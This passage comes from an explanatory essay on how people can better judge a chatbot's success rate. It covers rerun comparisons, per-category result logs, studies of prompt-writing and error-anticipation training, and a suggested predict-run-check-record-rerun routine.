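Side-by-side reruns could also test beliefs about prompts directly. In one possible design, whenever a user rewords a failed prompt, the interface would run the old and new versions five times each and show both sets of results. The reruns of the old prompt would provide the control that ordinary trial and error lacks. With only five runs of each, luck could still produce a difference. If both versions succeed half the time, the new one will come out ahead in 38% of such comparisons, though it will lead by three or more successes in only about 5%. The interface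 would therefore need to include a note telling users to ignore small leads.

### A record of results by task

Reruns show how much a model's output varies on one prompt, but a user needs results from many prompts to learn how often the model succeeds at a kind of task. An interface could record those results. In the design proposed here, the user would mark the first output of each task as right or wrong and choose a category, such as spreadsheet formulas or contract summaries. The software would then show the success rate for that category the next time the user asked for something similar.

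Such a log would correct several of the errors described so far. It would include failures that the user has forgotten or blamed on a badly written prompt. Separate categories would stop a success on a hard problem from raising the figure for easy ones. The log would need to record the first output, because otherwise a task that took four attempts would count the same as one that succeeded the first time.

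Marking each result as right or wrong may not be enough to give people an accurate impression of a system. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) used a simulated system that identified objects in photographs. Some participants only marked its results, while others also corrected the outlines it had drawn. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Both groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. In similar experiments, people adjusted lists of words that indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion. Corrections had no such effect there, and everyone thought the system was improving.

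These systems weren't chatbots, but the results suggest that a log should calculate the success rate itself rather than rely on the user's impression. They also suggest that it should ask for a simple mark rather than detailed corrections, since making those may leave people with too low an opinion of the system.

A log would need to cover many tasks to give a precise estimate of a model's success rate. After 14 successes in 20 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. After 70 successes in 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%, but by then the company may have replaced the model, and the old results might no longer apply.

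The log would also count any error the user missed as a correct output. In the earlier example, where the user missed 12 of the model's 30 errors in 100 tasks, the log would show 82% accuracy instead of 70%. Checking a random sample of the accepted outputs would show roughly how many errors the user missed. A thorough check of 20 of the 82 accepted outputs should find about three errors. Scaling that up to all 82 gives about 12 missed errors, which brings the estimate back to 70%.

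## Whether training improves people's judgment of a model

A log or a warning helps only in the product that includes it. Training could give people habits they take from one chatbot to the next, but what they learn depends on the course's purpose. Some courses teach people to write better prompts, while others teach them to predict where a model will fail or to judge the work they produce with its help.

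Someone can get better at one of these without improving at the others. A person who has learned to describe a spreadsheet precisely may get working formulas more often and still not know how often the formulas work. Someone who knows that a model miscounts objects in photographs may miss a mistake in a report they wrote with it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, likewise separates the quality of people's output from their understanding of it, the accuracy of their confidence, and how able they think they are.

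### Writing better prompts

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a course on stating requirements, the part of prompting that sets conditions the output must meet, such as starting each reply with a short summary. Thirty novices first looked at a working game and a working chatbot and wrote prompts to reproduce them. Half then practised for 40 minutes with a tutoring program that pointed out missing or incorrect requirements. The other half spent the same time on a standard YouTube tutorial and practice with ChatGPT. Everyone then wrote prompts for a different game and chatbot.

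Each prompt's score was the average of the percentage of requirements it stated correctly and the percentage of desired features that appeared in GPT-4o's output. The group that practised writing requirements improved from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the other group gained 0.7 points. An automatic tool for improving prompts raised the second group's gain to 7.3 points, but it never added the most unusual requirements, such as crossing out the winning squares in a game, unless the user had asked for them.

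The practice closely resembled the test, which probably helped the first group. Participants also worked out the requirements from a finished example, whereas people writing prompts for their own work often have to decide first what they want.

The trial can't show whether the course made people better judges of the model, because it didn't measure their estimates of how often the model would succeed. Its surveys covered topics such as participants' confidence and how productive they felt with ChatGPT.

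Better prompts could improve calibration without changing anyone's judgment. The user in the earlier example, who excused failures on vague prompts, estimated a 75% success rate when the true rate was 60%. If a course led this user to write only clear prompts, the success rate would rise to 71%, and the same estimate would be off by 4 points instead of 15. But the course might also raise the user's estimate, and the error could then stay as large as before.

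The design of the practice sessions could encourage such a rise. The tutoring program built its example output from a list of correct requirements and the learner's mistakes instead of running the learner's own prompt, so the examples reflected what the learner had specified and not the luck of one run. This probably made the lessons clearer. People who practised with ChatGPT found its responses unpredictable, and one reported becoming "frustrated with my communication skill with AI". But a learner who never sees a good prompt fail could conclude that every failure is caused by the prompt. Ma and colleagues ran the trained group's prompts on GPT-4o and found that the output scores had risen by only 13 points, although the requirement scores had risen by 25.

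### Predicting where a model will fail

A course can instead teach people which tasks a model does badly. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already fairly weak by the end of that year. Participants learned about its weaknesses and then answered MMLU questions with its help, but the lesson did not make their answers more accurate. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated why.

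They began by checking whether the model had weaknesses worth teaching. For each topic, they calculated two numbers:

- **Coverage:** the model's errors on the topic divided by all its errors.
- **Error ratio:** the model's wrong answers on the topic divided by its right answers on the topic.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a maths test, and on geometry it gets 30 answers wrong and 40 right. Geometry then has a coverage of 30%, which is its share of all the errors, and an error ratio of 0.75, which is its wrong answers divided by its right ones. A lesson about a topic with low coverage would prevent few errors, and a lesson about a topic with a low error ratio would warn people away from many right answers. Stringham and colleagues counted a topic as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5.

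Such topics did exist in a set of school maths problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. A lesson on GPT-4o would therefore be easier to remember, but it would leave out almost nine tenths of the model's errors on these problems.

Stringham and colleagues could find these topics easily because people had already labelled the questions. Without labels, software has to find and describe the patterns. Mozannar's method groups similar questions and has a language model describe each group. A simpler method gives GPT-4o all the questions the model got wrong and asks what they have in common. Another language model rated how well each method's descriptions matched the known weak topics. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on MMLU maths questions, the simpler method scored 4.5 out of 5 and Mozannar's scored 2.4. The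 participants in the 2023 study may therefore have learned vague or misleading lessons.

Mozannar and colleagues could also have missed a benefit of training because they measured team accuracy, which is how often a person working with the model gives the right answer. People can know that a model will probably be wrong without knowing the right answer themselves.

Heeding a warning can even lower team accuracy if the person has no better way than the model to get the answer. At an error ratio of 0.5, the model is still right two thirds of the time, while someone who ignores it and guesses on a four-option question will be right only a quarter of the time.

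Stringham and colleagues therefore measured how well people could anticipate the model's errors. They recruited 20 people, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Each participant said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then made the same 20 choices again. The descriptions came from the 2023 study, so they were not especially good.

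Even so, 18 of the 20 participants improved. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points among those without graduate training in computer science and by 11 points among the rest. The results varied greatly by topic, as these examples show:

| Topic | Anticipated correctly before the lesson | After the lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fit none of the descriptions | 0% | 63% |
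| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |

On the topics where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. The improvement on questions that fit none of the descriptions is hard to attribute to the patterns themselves. Participants may have drawn conclusions from a topic's absence, or the lesson may have changed how willing they were to use the model in general. No comparison group answered twice without a lesson, so seeing the questions again could also explain some of the improvement.

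This is the best evidence that people can learn to anticipate a language model's errors, but it concerns discrimination, the ability to tell which answers will be wrong. Participants did not estimate how often the model was right overall. The lessons would also mislead someone using a current model, which would easily do most of the elementary maths that GPT-3.5 Turbo got wrong.

### Teaching habits instead of weaknesses

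General habits should go out of date more slowly than a list of one model's weaknesses. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. It covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then practised in small groups. For each task, they predicted whether a given prompt would get a satisfactory answer, ran it, evaluated the answer, and, if necessary, revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

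Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini, to solve six science problems. Of them, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half of these prompts left out important information, though nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
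| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils' judgments of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt was complete. Judging an answer is closer to judging a model than writing a good prompt is, but the pupils judged single answers and did not estimate the model's success rate.

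The workshop may have made pupils more willing to replace any prompt, good or bad. Pupils who attended did not score significantly better than the others on a combined measure of how well they told complete prompts from incomplete ones. The clearest change was that they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after an incomplete prompt.

When pupils who hadn't attended the workshop rewrote a prompt that was already complete, their answers scored 4.3 points lower out of 20 than when they accepted a complete prompt. Workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher when they rewrote a complete prompt than when they accepted one. Someone who doesn't know which details matter can easily remove an important one while rewording, so advice to keep rewriting prompts could do harm. The size of this loss is uncertain, though, because the 40 pupils replaced only about 25 complete prompts between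 them.

The groups may also have differed from the start. The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Clerc and colleagues could not rule out a difference in science ability. Such a difference might explain the small gap in final scores, but it would less easily explain why one group asked so many more follow-up questions.

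### Learning how models work

Before the science problems, Clerc and colleagues gave the pupils a questionnaire about AI, including whether they knew the limits of ChatGPT. The answers had almost no correlation with the pupils' final scores (0.01). The questionnaire had not been validated for this age group, but the result is a reason to be cautious about courses that measure success by how much people say they know.

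In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) relied partly on such a measure to test LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next token, imitate sample answers, and choose whichever of two responses would earn a higher reward. The trial randomly assigned 274 American adults to either this tutorial or an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

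Afterwards, people who did the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video. Trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 with the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 with the video, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell in both groups because the tutorial and the video both discussed the limitations of AI. If so, acting out a model's training added little to the fall in trust.

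The tutorial did seem to change behaviour. Afterwards, a chatbot tried to persuade each participant to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated cause, or book a featured hotel. The odds that it succeeded were 42% lower in the tutorial group, though the difference was only just significant. Resisting persuasion may protect people from scams, but it's different from judging accuracy, because people can decline to donate to a charity without having caught a mistake.

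### Judging one's own work with AI

Another study found that people who reported more technical knowledge of AI were worse at judging their own results. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with help from GPT-4o. (The study later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.) Participants had to send the model at least one prompt per problem. Before and after the test, they estimated how many problems they would get right with the AI and without it, and how many the AI would get right alone.

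| | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Measured average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant with AI | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| AI alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participant without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (from an earlier study of other people) |

The study in the middle row estimated the model's actual reliability, which most trials in this area do not. Participants expected the AI to get 83% of the problems right, and after using it they estimated 89%. The model averaged 68% when Fernandes and colleagues ran it 100 times, so the participants' estimates became less accurate with use. Participants had no correct answers to check against, so any error they missed would have looked like a success.

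A few impossible answers may have distorted these averages. Fernandes and colleagues split participants into four groups by score, and in two of them the estimates for the AI vary more than a 0-to-20 scale allows. But the average estimate also rose in the other two groups, which show no sign of this problem.

Using AI didn't necessarily make people overestimate their own scores. In a second experiment with 452 people, those with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems and those without it by 3.9, even though all of them had been told they could earn a bonus for an accurate estimate.

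In both experiments, people who reported more technical understanding of AI on a questionnaire overestimated their scores by more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. Correlations of that size explain only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Ratings of practical skill with AI had no significant link to overestimation.

These correlations don't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence. Someone who overrates their score on a logic test may overrate their knowledge of AI for the same reason. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with little knowledge may overestimate their expertise. People who reported more technical understanding did not score significantly better in either experiment. To find out what training does, researchers would have to assign it at random and compare people's estimates with measured results. Fan and colleagues assigned a course at random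 but did not report such a comparison.

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, came closer in a trial with 704 people in the UK. Participants practised ten fraction problems, predicted how many of six further problems they could solve without AI, and then tried them. One group practised without AI, and the other four had an assistant that gave hints or, on request, the full answer. Two of these four also got feedback after each practice problem on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their learning, and what to watch for in their understanding.

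The feedback halved the odds that people asked for a full answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. Both results were significant on the one-sided tests Maier and colleagues had planned, but the second was close enough to the threshold that I'd like to see it replicated. People who got the feedback still did only about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

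Feedback did not significantly improve how accurately people predicted their own scores, or how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. People can therefore change how they use an assistant, and learn more as a result, without becoming better judges of their own ability.

Everyone in the trial saw the correct solution after each practice problem, so the feedback may have added little to people's sense of their own ability. The trial didn't test whether feedback changes estimates of the assistant's reliability, because participants predicted how they would score without AI, not how accurate the assistant would be.

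### A practice routine

The evidence supports trying a five-step routine: predict, run, check, record and rerun. No trial has tested the whole routine, and the support varies from step to step.

| Step | What the user does | Evidence from training or feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict | Writes down the chance that the first answer will be right | Tested in the school workshop, but only together with other habits |
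| Run | Sends the prompt they would normally write, in a new conversation | Running prompts was part of the workshop, but new conversations are untested |
| Check | Compares the answer with a source, a calculation or a test | Part of the workshop, and feedback on results helped in experiments with an older kind of aid |
| Record | Notes whether the first answer was right, and the kind of task | No direct test as a habit |
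| Rerun | Sends the same prompt again in another new conversation | No direct test as a habit |

Checking a model's results has the best support as a way to improve people's judgment of it. In the experiments by Strickland and colleagues, students learned after each ship whether the automated aid had been right, and their estimates moved towards its true reliability. The people who solved logic problems with GPT-4o didn't get this information, and their estimates moved away from the truth. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but users do need to check a model's results to learn its success rate.

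Users who predict a model's success rate before running it can compare their prediction with the result. Suppose someone requests 20 spreadsheet formulas, predicts that 85% will work, and finds that 14 do. If the true success rate were 85%, 14 or fewer would work only about 7% of the time, so the estimate is probably too high. Twenty tasks can reveal an error this large, but detecting a small one would take more.

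The predictions can also show whether the user knows which formulas will fail. If the predictions averaged 87% for the formulas that worked and 80% for those that didn't, the user can barely tell the two groups apart. The gap was similarly small for the people solving logic problems. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong.

Users can record results in a note or a spreadsheet instead of a log built into a chatbot. Either way, they should write down the first result of every task, including failures that seem to be the prompt's fault.

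A rerun is most useful just before the user rewords a failed prompt, since it can show that new wording isn't needed. The user should check the second answer as carefully as the first.

This takes time, so it best suits tasks that people repeat often and can check fairly easily. A user could try it on 20 such tasks when they start using a model, and again after a major update. Someone with a single legal question can't build a record this way and would do better to spend the time checking the answer.
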